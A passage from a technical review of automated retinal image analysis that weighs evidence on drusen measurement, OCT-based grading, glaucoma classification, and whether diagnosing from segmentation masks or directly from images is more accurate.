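Removing small specks affects the drusen count more than the total area. At 18 micrometres per pixel, a druse 40 micrometres across covers about four pixels and could easily be mistaken for a speck. If an eye has 130 drusen with a total area of 0.77 square millimetres, deleting 30 that small would cut the count by 23% but the area by only 5%. An error in the scale affects the area more. If the distance to the disc is really 3,300 micrometres, a druse of 130 micrometres would be measured as 118 and classed as medium instead of large, and every area would be 17% too small.

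Grouping can greatly change the count and the largest diameter. Suppose two round drusen, each five pixels (90 micrometres) across, lie one pixel apart. They stay separate if the network gives the pixel between them a probability of 0.45, but at 0.55 they merge into a single druse 11 pixels (198 micrometres) across.

| | Separate | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| Number of drusen | 2 | 1 |
| Largest diameter | 90 micrometres | 198 micrometres |
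| Total area | 0.0136 mm² | 0.0139 mm² |
| Stage | Early AMD | Intermediate AMD |

The area has grown by about 2%. The stages in the last row come from the grading protocol that van Grinsven and colleagues used, in which 1 to 15 medium drusen mean early AMD and a single large druse means intermediate AMD.

Human graders also have to decide whether to outline soft drusen separately or as one patch, because these drusen have blurred edges and often run together. Van Grinsven and colleagues left this decision to their two graders. On 52 photographs, one grader marked an average of 130 drusen per photograph and the other 199, or 52% more. The total areas they outlined differed less, by 31%, at 0.77 and 1.01 square millimetres.

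Area is thus more stable than count or diameter when drusen merge, but the expert committee's staging and the AREDS simplified scale use the largest diameter. Some research scales record number and area in broad categories. *Ocular Risk Factors for Exudative AMD* describes an international system with categories such as "20 or more" drusen, or less than 10% of the area covered. A small measurement error changes the category only when the value is near a boundary.

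### Agreement with graders on photographs

Early programs relied on hand-written rules. Mora, Vieira and colleagues (2011), in *Automated drusen detection in retinal images using analytical modelling algorithms*, treated the photograph as a landscape in which brighter pixels are higher. After evening out the lighting, their program followed the slope uphill from each pixel and grouped the pixels that led to the same peak into one druse. This method separates two overlapping drusen if the brightness dips enough between them. The program then fitted a bell-shaped surface to each druse and drew the edge where that surface rose 18% above the background.

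Eight graders outlined the drusen in 22 photographs. Mora and colleagues compared the total areas from the graders and a program using the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), the share of the variation in the measurements that comes from real differences between eyes rather than from differences between the people or programs measuring them. An ICC of 1 means perfect agreement. The program's ICC with the graders' average was 0.92, and the graders' ICC with one another averaged 0.88. Two outlines can have the same area but cover different spots, and agreement was much weaker pixel by pixel, with a kappa of 0.58 for the program and 0.60 for the graders.

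These results probably overstate the program's performance. Mora and colleagues left out the five photographs on which the graders disagreed most. In one of these, the program and two graders marked nothing, while another grader marked a larger area than in most of the other photographs. They also chose the 18% setting by comparing the program with the graders on the same set of photographs. The method is meant to separate overlapping drusen, but they did not compare its counts with the graders'.

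Van Grinsven and colleagues trained a program on examples to distinguish drusen from other bright spots. It outlined each candidate and used 109 features, such as shape, colour and distance to the nearest neighbour, to estimate the probability that it was a druse. The researchers kept the difficult photographs in the test but excluded eyes with reticular pseudodrusen.

| Measurement | Program and first grader | Program and second grader | Between the graders |
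|---|---|---|---|
| Total area, ICC | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Largest diameter, ICC | 0.69 at most | 0.69 at most | 0.79 |

Errors on individual drusen partly cancel out in a total area, but a single badly outlined druse can determine the largest diameter. The program's largest diameters averaged 0.25 millimetres, close to the graders' 0.27 and 0.25. But they varied only about half as much from eye to eye as the first grader's, which suggests that the program tended to underestimate the size of very large drusen, overestimate that of small ones, or both. Each pixel in the photographs covered about 18 micrometres, so a mistake of one pixel on each side of a druse changes its measured diameter by 36 micrometres, more than half the width of the medium size class.

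Despite this, the program distinguished high-risk from low-risk eyes well in a separate set of 355 photographs, with an AUC of about 0.95 against either grader. It sorted the candidates into size bins 10 micrometres wide and added up the probabilities in each bin, so a candidate with a probability of 0.5 counted as half a druse. A second classifier then estimated the risk from these totals, rather than applying the clinical rule to the largest diameter. This makes the result less sensitive to any one druse, but it also means that a clinician who corrected the largest diameter reported beside the risk would not change the risk.

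### Grading drusen without outlining them

Neural networks removed the need to design features by hand, but many early ones did not measure lesions. In Pead, Megaw and colleagues' (2019) review, *Automated detection of age-related macular degeneration in color fundus photography*, the two studies in which a network learned its own features both used it to produce a diagnosis or severity grade directly.

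DeepSeeNet, which uses three separate networks to grade drusen size, pigment abnormalities and late AMD, is somewhere in between. Peng and colleagues cropped each photograph to a square around the macula, shrank it to 224 by 224 pixels and trained the networks on 58,402 images. The training labels were grades that a reading centre had assigned for the AREDS trial, so nobody had to trace drusen.

The program graded drusen size correctly in 74% of eyes, compared with 70% for retinal specialists, and pigment in 89%, compared with 81%. It got the patient's overall score right in 67% of cases, compared with 60% for the specialists. The reading centre's grades were both the training labels and the reference standard. This gave the program an advantage over the 88 specialists, because it had learned that centre's conventions from tens of thousands of examples.

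The overall score can be correct even when a marker is wrong, as it was for the hypothetical patient scored earlier, and this probably happens often. If the errors were independent, the program would have graded drusen and pigment correctly in both eyes of only about 44% of patients, compared with the 67% who got a correct score. The errors are unlikely to be independent, so the comparison is rough.

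DeepSeeNet gives clinicians exactly the grades that the AREDS scale requires, without having to decide whether two touching drusen are one. However, it does not report the location, number or area of the drusen. A druse of 130 micrometres and one of 400 get the same grade, so a clinician cannot follow growth within the "large" class.

The network may not measure diameters at all. If the cropped square covers 6 millimetres of retina, each pixel is about 27 micrometres wide, and a druse at the 125-micrometre limit is less than five pixels across. The network could be responding partly to the total amount of drusen, which tends to be greater in eyes with large drusen. Peng and colleagues produced heat maps whose bright areas matched visible drusen in the examples they showed, but these maps could look much the same whether the network responded to size or amount.

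### Drusen as bumps on an OCT scan

An OCT scan of the macula consists of many parallel slices through the retina. Drusen form between the retinal pigment epithelium, a thin layer of pigmented cells, and Bruch's membrane beneath it. They push the pigment layer upwards, so a program can measure them as bumps in that layer:

drusen volume = sum of (actual height − expected height) × area of retina that each height covers

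The expected height is where the pigment layer would lie without drusen. A dome-shaped druse 200 micrometres wide and 60 high has a volume of about 0.001 cubic millimetres. If two such drusen touch, their combined volume is the same whether the software counts one or two.

Volume still depends on how the software estimates the expected height of the pigment layer. *Comparability of automated drusen volume measurements in age-related macular degeneration* (Garzone, Terheyden and colleagues, 2022) compared two makes of scanner, each with its own software, on 380 eyes. The software for the Cirrus scanner fits a smooth surface to the pigment layer. The software for the Spectralis scanner uses a neural network to find the pigment layer and Bruch's membrane, and assumes the healthy pigment layer lies a fixed distance above the membrane. Both programs ignore bumps less than about 20 micrometres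 high.

In eyes with intermediate AMD, the average drusen volume was 0.131 cubic millimetres on Spectralis and 0.063 on Cirrus. The ICC between them was 0.81 when this consistent difference was ignored and 0.71 when it was counted as disagreement. An earlier study had found that a volume above 0.03 on Cirrus signals a higher risk of progression, and Garzone and colleagues calculate that the equivalent on Spectralis is 0.083. A doctor who applied the Cirrus limit to a Spectralis scan would therefore label too many patients as high-risk. Nobody outlined the drusen by hand, so the comparison can't show which program is closer to the true volume. It also can't show how much of the difference comes from the scanners rather than the software.

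In intermediate AMD, where drusen are large, Spectralis scans with 241 slices and with 25 slices gave almost identical drusen volumes (ICC 0.993). In early AMD, the program detected drusen in 68% of eyes with the dense scan and 36% with the sparse one. The slices in the sparse scan are about 240 micrometres apart, so a medium druse, at most 125 micrometres across, can lie entirely between two of them. Cirrus, despite its 200 slices, detected drusen in only 15% of eyes with early AMD.

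Some systems combine drusen with other OCT markers. *A Clinically Explainable AI-Based Grading System for Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Elsharkawy, Sharafeldeen and colleagues, 2024) describes one that detects drusen from the curvature of the retinal layers, uses neural networks to find fluid, abnormal tissue and merged layers, and measures the layers' thickness and brightness. A decision tree first separates scans with severely disrupted layers, which suggest late AMD, and sorts them into atrophy, active or inactive neovascular disease, and diseases other than AMD. It sorts the remaining scans into early AMD, intermediate AMD, and eyes that are healthy or have some other disease.

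The system classified 91% of 1,285 images correctly, and a clinician can follow which branch a scan took. But the 91% measures only the accuracy of the final classes, not how accurately the system measured drusen or fluid. The system could correctly classify a scan with severely disrupted layers even if it had missed every druse.

Size and volume also omit what drusen look like inside. *Radiomic Characterization and Automated Classification of Drusen Substructure Phenotype* (2025) describes more than 400 drusen, some with unusually bright or dark cores and some shaped like cones. Measures of brightness, texture and shape distinguished these types well, with AUCs of about 0.9. But the same measures, applied to the whole space between the pigment layer and Bruch's membrane, predicted only weakly which eyes would develop atrophy, with AUCs of 0.59 to 0.64 over one to three years.

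### Telling drusen from reticular pseudodrusen

Reticular pseudodrusen look similar to drusen but lie above the pigment layer instead of below it. *Deep Learning-Based Detection of Reticular Pseudodrusen in Age-Related Macular Degeneration* (Kumar, Bagdasarova and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis linking them to a nearly fivefold higher risk of geographic atrophy. They may also affect treatment. In a trial of a laser treatment for intermediate AMD, treated patients developed late AMD at about a quarter of the rate of untreated patients if they had no pseudodrusen, but at more than twice the rate if they did. The researchers found this in an analysis after the trial, so it needs confirmation.

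Graders using ordinary fundus photographs miss about half to three-quarters of the eyes in which OCT shows pseudodrusen. Programs that measure drusen volume on OCT may also handle pseudodrusen poorly, because the deposits sit on top of the layer whose height the software measures. In Garzone and colleagues' study, eyes with pseudodrusen had slightly lower average drusen volumes than other eyes with intermediate AMD. A low volume can therefore be falsely reassuring.

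Schwartz, Khalid and colleagues (2022), in *A deep learning framework for the detection and quantification of drusen*, trained a network to outline drusen and pseudodrusen on scans from UK Biobank, a large British health study. The network also distinguishes the first stage of pseudodrusen, a faint, diffuse layer of grainy material, from later stages, in which mounds distort or break through the layer above. Three specialists outlined the deposits on the test scans.

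| Area measured | Program and graders, mean ICC | Between graders, ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Drusen | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Pseudodrusen, all stages | 0.61 | 0.68 |

Agreement on the separate stages was poor, with ICCs below 0.5 for both the program and the specialists. Specialists evidently agree more easily on the amount of pseudodrusen than on its stage.

The program also missed some lesions despite the agreement on area. With the most experienced specialist as the reference, it found fewer individual drusen than either of the other two specialists at the same rate of false alarms. Schwartz and colleagues report an AUC of 0.99 for another network, which identifies eyes with either kind of deposit, but they excluded eyes with a single deposit or doubtful ones, which a clinic could not do.

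Kumar and colleagues trained their network only on definite pseudodrusen, those that visibly distorted or broke through the layer above, because graders agree poorly about fainter ones. On 250 slices, the network's outlines had an average Dice score of 0.76 against those of four specialists, whose outlines averaged 0.68 against one another. Most of this gap comes from one specialist, without whom the averages are about 0.81 for the network and 0.78 between specialists. The scores are higher than they would be for pseudodrusen alone, because a slice counted as a perfect 1 if both outlines being compared were empty, and 55 of the 125 eyes had no pseudodrusen.

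The stronger evidence comes from 1,017 eyes in five other groups of patients. The program detected pseudodrusen with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.95 and 0.96 for two specialists. All the scans came from Spectralis machines, so the program was not tested on a new make of scanner. It decided whether an eye had pseudodrusen from the share of the scan that they occupied, but Kumar and colleagues did not compare that share with specialists' measurements in these eyes.

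### RetSAM and the lesions of diabetic retinopathy

*A General Model for Retinal Segmentation and Quantification* (Wang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) presents RetSAM, a model that outlines the vessels, the optic disc and cup, and more than 20 types of lesion in a fundus photograph. Fixed rules then convert these outlines into over 30 measurements, including the vertical cup-to-disc ratio (VCDR), the widths of the rim and vessels, and the number, area and size class of each type of lesion.

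Few photographs have outlines for all of these structures, so Wang and colleagues trained RetSAM in stages. They trained separate networks on private photographs that experts had outlined, including 42,898 with lesions. These networks then labelled about 160,000 public photographs, and the team kept only labels with a confidence above 0.75. They trained a single network on these labels, then adjusted its output stages using the experts' outlines. The network has a shared encoder and a separate decoder for each group of structures.

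The team tested the masks on 17 public datasets. Four of these contain diabetic retinopathy lesions. The Dice scores below are for a version of RetSAM that the team trained further on each dataset.

| Dataset | Hard exudates | Haemorrhages | Cotton wool spots | Microaneurysms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDR | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.31 |
| E-ophtha | 0.57 | not tested | not tested | 0.40 |
| FGADR | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.34 |
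| IDRiD | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

Microaneurysms have the lowest scores in every dataset, partly because contour errors lower the score more for small objects, as with the optic cup. An outline drawn one pixel too far out all the way round gives a Dice score of 0.95 for a round lesion 40 pixels wide but only 0.62 for one four pixels wide. RetSAM shrinks each photograph to 640 by 640 pixels, which leaves many microaneurysms only a few pixels across. One competing program scored 0.62 for microaneurysms on IDRiD, but it scored only 0.14 on E-ophtha and produced no valid masks for them on the other two datasets.

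Inexact edges are only part of the problem. Depending on the dataset, between 56% and 80% of the pixels that RetSAM labelled as microaneurysm lay outside the experts' outlines. On three of the four datasets, at least one rival had a smaller share of pixels outside the outlines, although Wang and colleagues describe RetSAM's masks for these lesions as more precise than those of its rivals.

However, the Dice score is a poor guide to how segmentation errors affect diagnosis. The mildest grade of diabetic retinopathy depends on whether there are any microaneurysms. A program could outline all of them badly and still get the grade right, while one false detection in a healthy eye would be enough to cause a false diagnosis. A better test would count how many microaneurysms the program finds and how many false ones it adds per photograph.

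Some systems outline these lesions but don't use measurements of them. In *Quasi-multimodal-based pathophysiological feature learning for retinal disease diagnosis*, a network learns to map the same four types of lesion, but the part that grades the disease receives the network's internal features rather than lesion counts or areas.

After further training on a dataset for diabetic retinopathy screening, RetSAM had a Dice score of 0.40 for drusen on 198 photographs from that dataset, compared with 0.16 for the best rival. These photographs may not be representative of people with AMD, who often have more and larger drusen. Without the further training, RetSAM scored 0.20 for drusen and produced no valid masks of microaneurysms on any of the four diabetic datasets. A clinic that used RetSAM as supplied might therefore get much worse results than the scores after training suggest.

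Wang and colleagues did not compare RetSAM's lesion counts, sizes or areas with graders' measurements, and the Dice scores don't show whether those measurements are accurate. For example, a program might outline ten of an eye's 20 equal-sized drusen perfectly, miss the other ten and mark ten harmless spots of the same size. Its Dice score would be 0.5. Its count, largest diameter and total area would all be correct, even though half of what it measured was not drusen.

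## Two-stage and direct classifiers compared on the same patients

Masks and measurements contain errors and leave out much of the image, so a diagnosis computed only from them could be less accurate than one computed from the image itself. To measure any loss of accuracy, researchers have to train a two-stage system and a direct classifier on the same patients, then test both on the same new patients. The best-known comparison of this kind found no difference in accuracy.

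### The Moorfields experiment

*Clinically applicable deep learning for diagnosis and referral in retinal disease* (De Fauw, Ledsam and colleagues, 2018) describes a system built at DeepMind and Moorfields Eye Hospital in London that uses OCT scans to recommend how soon a patient with suspected macular disease should see a specialist. The four options are urgent, semi-urgent, routine and observation only.

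1. Segment. A three-dimensional version of U-Net gives every point in the scan one of 15 labels, which cover normal tissue, signs of disease such as fluid, and image artefacts.
2. Classify. A second network receives only this map. It gives a probability for each of the four referrals and for ten diagnoses.
3. Average. The team trained five copies of each network from different random starting points. Each of the five classifiers processes each of the five maps, and the system averages the 25 results.

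The copies are useful because parts of many scans are ambiguous. The five maps differ in those parts, so the final average reflects several plausible interpretations of the scan.

To train the first network, ophthalmologists outlined the tissues in 877 scans, but only in about three of the 128 slices in each. That took about as much work as outlining 21 whole scans. The second network learned from 14,884 scans of 7,621 patients, which the first network outlined instead of people. The referral labels for these scans came from an automated search of hospital notes and clinicians' review of the scans.

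The test used 997 other patients. The reference standard was the referral each patient should have had, judged from the final diagnosis in their later records. The system got 5.5% of referrals wrong, and none of its mistakes sent an urgent patient to observation only. Four retina specialists and four optometrists judged the same scans. The best two, both retina specialists, were wrong 6.7% and 6.8% of the time, which was not significantly different from the system. The other six did significantly worse. When the experts could also use a fundus photograph and notes about the patient, five of the eight did about as well as the system.

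To build the direct classifier, De Fauw and colleagues added a small layer to the start of the second network's design and trained five copies on the 14,884 raw scans. The direct classifier's error was also 5.5%.

The team concludes that this validates the two-stage design, since it offers clinical advantages without losing accuracy. The result rules out a large loss of accuracy, but the comparison slightly favored the two-stage system, which had ten networks instead of five and for which experts had outlined 877 scans. The direct network also used training settings that the team had chosen for the second stage. With equal effort, the direct network might have done a little better. The test could not have detected a small difference, because by the team's calculation any error rate between 3.9% and 7.3% would have been statistically indistinguishable from 5.5%.

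The two systems may also have misclassified different patients, even though their error totals are equal. They would be nearly interchangeable if they shared 50 of their roughly 55 errors, but if they shared only five, each would correctly classify many of the patients the other got wrong, and a hospital would do better to run both.

The tie weakens one argument for the two-stage design. De Fauw and colleagues write that direct networks typically need millions of labelled scans because they have to learn every combination of disease and scanner quirk at once. Their own direct network needed only 14,884, but those scans all came from one type of scanner, so the comparison did not really test the argument.

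### Changing the scanner

All the scans so far came from a Topcon machine. De Fauw and colleagues then tried the system on 116 patients scanned with a Spectralis, whose images have higher contrast and show more of the tissue beneath the retina. The system got 46.6% of the referrals wrong. Its segmentation networks had labelled the unfamiliar detail as extra layers of retina, and their five maps differed widely.

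Ophthalmologists outlined 527 slices from 152 other Spectralis scans. The team retrained the segmentation networks on these and the original 877 scans, using separate first few layers for each type of scanner to compensate for differences in appearance. The error fell to 3.4%, although the team did not change the classification networks or give them any Spectralis scans with referral labels.

The fall from 54 wrong referrals to four is far too large to be luck, and is good evidence that the design has a real advantage. The classification networks could evidently apply what they had learned about disease from the Topcon scans to maps from the other scanner.

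But 116 patients are too few to estimate the new error rate precisely. Four errors are consistent with a true rate of about 1% to 9%, so the system could be better or worse on Spectralis scans than on Topcon scans. These patients may also have been easier to refer correctly, since five specialists who had the photographs and notes as well as the scans each made only two to four errors. The clinic sees more than 50 common diagnoses, so the test included only about two patients per diagnosis on average. All of them attended the same hospital group, so the test provides little evidence of how the system would perform on patients elsewhere.

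A smaller trial with a third make of scanner, the Cirrus, gave less impressive results. The original system got ten of 61 scans wrong. After the team retrained the segmentation networks with six outlined Cirrus scans, the system still got six wrong (9.8%), possibly because six scans were too few for retraining.

De Fauw and colleagues compared the direct network with the two-stage system only on Topcon scans. Like the two-stage system, the direct network would presumably have done badly on Spectralis scans at first, but training it on some labelled Spectralis scans might have fixed that. The experiment therefore shows that a two-stage system can adapt to a new scanner with little extra work, but not whether a direct classifier could do the same.

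### The REFUGE contest

*REFUGE Challenge* (Orlando, Fu and colleagues, 2019) describes the rules and results of a 2018 contest that compared many designs on the same photographs. The organisers divided 1,200 fundus photographs, 120 of them from people with glaucoma, into three equal sets. Teams trained on the first set, which came with diagnoses and outlines of the cup and disc. They could submit results for the second set up to five times. The 12 best teams then received the last 400 photographs at a conference in Granada and had three hours to return a glaucoma score and a mask for each photograph. The training photographs came from a Zeiss camera and the other two sets came from a Canon camera, so every team had to cope with a change of equipment.

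One team, CUHKMED, outlined the cup and disc, calculated the VCDR and ranked the eyes by that number alone. It came third without training a glaucoma classifier.

| Team | How it scored each eye for glaucoma | AUC | Average VCDR error |
|---|---|---|---|
| VRT | Direct network, with a map of the regions to concentrate on | 0.989 | 0.053 |
| SDSAIRC | Direct network combined with the VCDR | 0.982 | 0.067 |
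| CUHKMED | VCDR alone | 0.964 | 0.045 |
| NKSG | Direct network | 0.959 | 0.047 |
| Masker | Direct networks combined with the VCDR | 0.952 | 0.041 |
| AIML | Direct networks | 0.846 | 0.047 |

The table shows six of the 12 teams. The VCDR from the specialists' outlines had an AUC of 0.947, which would have placed eighth. The difference between that and CUHKMED's result could easily be due to chance, but VRT did significantly better than both. When comparing an eye with glaucoma to one without, VRT ranked the wrong eye as more likely to have glaucoma in about 1% of pairs, and CUHKMED in about 4%.

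Relying on one ratio was therefore somewhat less accurate than using the best classifier, but it still beat nine of the other 11 teams, most of which had used large networks designed for ordinary photographs. Those teams probably struggled because the training set contained only 40 eyes with glaucoma. VRT made up for the shortage with photographs from other public collections, which earlier models had labelled automatically. Its win may therefore owe as much to the extra data as to the direct design. SDSAIRC's second place suggests that the ratio and the direct network each provided information the other lacked, such as signs of damage outside the disc, which the ratio ignores.

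More accurate outlines did not reliably lead to better diagnoses. Masker had the smallest VCDR error of all 12 teams and combined its ratios with a direct network, but it came sixth in classification, while SDSAIRC came second with the third-largest error. Across teams, Dice scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96 for the disc and from 0.69 to 0.88 for the cup, and average VCDR errors ranged from 0.041 to 0.154. A majority vote among the masks of three leading teams reduced the error to 0.040. Errors in this combined ratio were smaller in eyes with glaucoma, probably because a large, deep cup has a clearer edge. This helps a classifier based on the ratio detect the disease.

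The organisers' definition of glaucoma also made it easier to predict from the VCDR. A patient needed repeated loss in visual field tests plus damage to the optic nerve, and damage meant a VCDR above 0.7, thinning of the nerve fibre layer, or both. The ratio was therefore part of the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. But the organisers also deliberately included healthy eyes with unusually large discs, which often have high ratios, and this made the ratio less predictive. It is impossible to tell from the published scores which choice had more effect.

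### Grades or unnamed features in AMD

Drusen and pigment changes define the early and intermediate stages of AMD, but they do not fully determine whether the disease will progress. Predicting progression is therefore a harder test of how much information is lost by relying on these markers. *Predicting risk of late age-related macular degeneration using deep learning* compares two ways to make that prediction from the same photographs.

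Both versions start from DeepSeeNet's networks for drusen and pigment. One uses the networks' final grades. The other uses the 128 numbers that each network computes just before the grade. Two networks and two eyes give 512 numbers per patient, none with a clinical name, and the team kept the 16 most useful. In both versions, a Cox model combines the image information with the patient's age and smoking history to estimate the risk of late AMD.

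The team trained the Cox models on 2,364 people from AREDS and a later trial, AREDS2, and tested them on 601 others. They measured accuracy with the C-statistic, which is similar to an AUC. It is the percentage of pairs of people in which the one who developed late AMD first, or was the only one to develop it, had the higher predicted risk.

| Prediction over five years | Late AMD | Geographic atrophy | Neovascular AMD |
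|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed features | 86.4 | 89.6 | 81.1 |
| Drusen and pigment grades | 85.1 | 87.8 | 80.2 |
| Retinal specialists' grades in an online risk calculator | 82.0 | 82.6 | 80.0 |

The unnamed features did slightly better each time. The published margins of error are only about 0.2 points, which seems too small for a test with 601 people. They probably describe how precisely the team estimated an average over 200 resamplings of the data, not how much the result would change with different patients. If so, a gap of 1.3 points could be partly or wholly due to chance.

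The 1.3-point gap did recur when the team trained the models on AREDS alone and tested them on all 1,121 eligible people from AREDS2, with C-statistics of 71.0 for the features and 69.7 for the grades. One would expect detailed features to have a larger advantage in this group, because nearly everyone in it already had large drusen and the drusen grade could hardly separate them. For geographic atrophy the gap nearly vanished, at 75.3 against 75.0. When the team trained on AREDS alone and tested on the original 601 people, the grades predicted geographic atrophy slightly better than the features did.

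The grades can miss differences between patients. Two of the patients were 73, smoked, and had the maximum score of 4 on the AREDS simplified scale, but one developed late AMD after two years and the other after five. The online calculator gave both a risk of 41%, while the model with unnamed features gave the first a risk of 75% and the second 59%. These are only two examples, chosen by the developers, so they are weak evidence of accuracy.

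The team also replaced the networks' grades with those of the human reading centre, the reference standard, and the C-statistic rose from 85.1 to 85.8. Taken at face value, this rise means that grading errors explain about half of the 1.3-point gap. The coarseness of the grades would explain the rest.

However, neither version is a fully direct classifier, because the 512 numbers came from networks trained to grade drusen and pigment, not to predict late AMD. A network trained directly on patients' outcomes might find other warning signs in the photograph, or it might not have enough cases to learn from. Rounding the networks' information into a few clinical grades made the predictions only slightly worse, but the study did not measure how much information the networks had already discarded.

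### Masks, photographs or both

SegImgNet, from Luo and colleagues, allows a more direct comparison because it has separate branches for the photograph and the mask. For glaucoma, the photograph branch alone had an AUC of 0.984, against 0.955 for the mask branch alone. Luo and colleagues also tested the system on 7,811 photographs of premature babies, some of whom had signs of retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the growing retinal vessels. There the AUC was 0.908 with the photograph branch alone, 0.892 with the mask branch alone and 0.921 with both. The results varied by 0.01 to 0.02 between rounds of testing, so the gap between the single branches may not be real.

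Using masks probably reduced accuracy less in retinopathy of prematurity than in glaucoma because of the signs doctors look for. In retinopathy of prematurity, they look for widened and twisted vessels, which a vessel mask can show well. Diagnosing glaucoma depends on the rim of the optic disc and on other signs that a mask may not include.

The mask branch, however, received the segmentation network's internal features as well as the finished mask, and those features can carry information from the photograph that the mask omits. Three older systems that classified from masks alone reached AUCs of 0.850, 0.890 and 0.915 on the glaucoma photographs, while three that used only photographs reached 0.925 to 0.970. The weakest mask system used a map of the blood vessels, which doesn't show the edge of the cup, so its low score reflects the choice of mask more than a general weakness of two-stage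 systems.

### Classifiers that receive a table

Some systems summarise each patient in a short list of numbers before making a diagnosis. Ma, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Early diagnosis program for multimodal primary open-angle glaucoma based on clinical process*, used 13: age, eye pressure, three visual field test results, the thickness of the nerve fibre layer in six sectors on OCT, and the vertical and horizontal cup-to-disc ratios. A segmentation network measured the two ratios from fundus photographs, and the other numbers came from instruments and records. A small statistical model then classified each eye as early glaucoma, suspected glaucoma or healthy.

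The best model had an AUC of 0.986. Its accuracy was 94.8%, compared with 94.9% for glaucoma specialists and 87.3% for general ophthalmologists. Logistic regression, which essentially uses a weighted sum of the 13 numbers, had almost the same AUC at 0.983, so those numbers evidently contained the information needed and the choice of classifier hardly mattered.

With the two cup-to-disc ratios alone, the AUC fell to 0.857. This is much lower than the AUC for VCDR in REFUGE, but the task was harder. All the glaucoma was early, and the model also had to separate it from suspected cases. The average VCDR was 0.75 in early glaucoma, 0.66 in suspected cases and 0.52 in healthy eyes. With the OCT thicknesses alone, the AUC was 0.976.

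Ma and colleagues acknowledge two reasons why these figures are probably too high. First, doctors had used many of the same measurements to decide which eyes had glaucoma. For example, a cup-to-disc ratio above 0.6 was one of the criteria for early disease. Second, the 301 records came from only 176 patients, and the same person's records could appear in both training and test data. The study did not include a direct classifier, so it can't show whether a network given the raw photographs and scans would have done better.

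The same circularity affects simpler systems. *Enhanced glaucoma classification through advanced segmentation* (2025) reports an accuracy of 96.9% on Drishti-GS for a classifier that uses only the cup-to-disc ratio and measurements of the rim. According to Orlando and colleagues, the people who labelled Drishti-GS made their diagnoses from the photographs alone. If they relied mainly on the size of the cup and the width of the rim, a classifier that measures both should agree with them, whether or not the patients had glaucoma.

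### Training one network on both tasks

A developer can also train a single network to outline and diagnose at once. The two tasks share an encoder, and training reduces a combined loss:

total loss = diagnosis loss + λ × outline loss

The developer chooses λ, which sets how much weight the outlines get in training. If λ is 0, the result is an ordinary direct classifier. With a larger λ, the encoder also has to learn features that locate the lesions or anatomy, and these may help with the diagnosis. The encoder can learn a good deal from few outlined pictures, because a mask labels every pixel while a diagnosis gives only one label per picture.

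*Enhancing medical explainability in deep learning for age-related macular degeneration diagnosis* (2025) introduces DLMX, a network of this type that classifies AMD and outlines lesions in fundus photographs. In *Multi-task deep learning for glaucoma detection from color fundus images* (2022), Pascal, Perdomo and colleagues apply joint training to glaucoma, partly because expert labels are so expensive that each should serve several related tasks.

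Two of the REFUGE teams shared features between segmentation and glaucoma classification, and neither did especially well. SMILEDeepDR adapted a segmentation network to also give a glaucoma score and came seventh, with an AUC of 0.951. NightOwl diagnosed glaucoma from the features inside its segmentation networks and came tenth, with an AUC of 0.910. The teams differed in too many other ways for these rankings to count against joint training. A proper test would be to train the same network twice on the same patients, once with the outline loss and once without.

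Developers can also train for segmentation and classification in sequence. In *Building medical image classifiers with very limited data using segmentation networks*, Wong, Syeda-Mahmood and Moradi (2018) first trained a network to outline structures, then used its internal features to train a small classifier. They compare this to how radiologists learn anatomy before diagnosis. The classifier sorted brain scans into no tumour or one of two tumour types with 82% accuracy after training on 91 scans, and heart scans into nine anatomical levels with 86% accuracy after training on 108 images.

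Wong and colleagues also tried to avoid tracing by hand. In one version, software divided each training image into regions by brightness alone, and the network learned to reproduce those regions. The regions have no medical meaning, but a network can still learn about shapes and edges from them. This is only possible because nobody intends to use the regions as measurements.

Joint and sequential training can thus make a diagnosis more accurate without making it depend on the mask. If a clinician erased every druse from the displayed mask, such a network's diagnosis would not change unless the developer had designed the classifier to use the mask.

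### Recasting classification as segmentation

Hooper, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A case for reframing automated medical image classification as segmentation* that outlining should replace direct classification more widely in radiology. They note that developers have usually preferred classification because its labels were cheaper, but that newer methods have greatly reduced the cost of training segmentation networks.

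When a disease occupies a definite part of the image, as a tumour does, a network that outlines it can also classify the scan by whether it has marked any tumour. The mask therefore provides the tumour's location as well as the answer a direct classifier would give. A direct classifier's training labels indicate only that there is a tumour somewhere among perhaps a million pixels, so it has to identify the relevant pixels by comparing many scans. A segmentation network is trained on outlines that mark those pixels from the first scan.

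Segmenting first should also protect against misleading clues. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by putting a drain in the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show a drain too. A direct classifier can score well by detecting drains and then miss untreated patients. A network trained to outline the collapsed lung itself isn't rewarded for marking the drain.

Hooper and colleagues report that segmentation performed better with up to ten times fewer labelled images. It raised sensitivity in certain rare groups of patients by up to 161%, and AUC in tests with misleading clues by up to 45%. These gains are relative, so a sensitivity of 0.20 that rose by 161% would reach 0.52, still leaving almost half the cases undetected. They are also the best results from a range of experiments, so a developer can expect smaller gains on a typical task.

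The argument carries over only partly to eye disease. Finding a hard exudate or haemorrhage, like finding a tumour, is itself a sign of disease. But every healthy eye has an optic disc and nearly every one has a cup, so finding them doesn't indicate disease. The diagnosis depends on their measurements, and a network can outline both quite well and still get the cup-to-disc ratio wrong.

### When the two designs should tie

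No classifier can get more information about the disease out of a mask than was in the original picture, because the mask is computed from the picture. With unlimited training data, a direct classifier should therefore do at least as well as one that works from the mask. Real developers have limited data, so it helps to split the error into two parts:

error = error that would remain with unlimited training data + extra error from limited training data

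Going through a mask can only raise the first part or leave it unchanged. It often lowers the second, because a map with a few labelled tissues is much simpler to learn from than a raw picture. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the first part is 3% for pictures and 5% for masks:

| Patients with a known diagnosis | Direct classifier | Classifier that uses masks |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3% + 10% = 13% | 5% + 3% = 8% |
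| 50,000 | 3% + 1% = 4% | 5% + 0.5% = 5.5% |

The two-stage system does better than the direct classifier when trained on few patients, but the direct classifier overtakes it as the number grows. The real results roughly fit this pattern. In REFUGE, with 40 cases of glaucoma to learn from, a single ratio beat most of the direct networks, and the team that beat it by the widest margin had used extra data. With thousands of photographs, Luo and colleagues' photograph branch did better than their mask branch. At Moorfields, 14,884 scans were apparently enough for the direct network to match the two-stage system.

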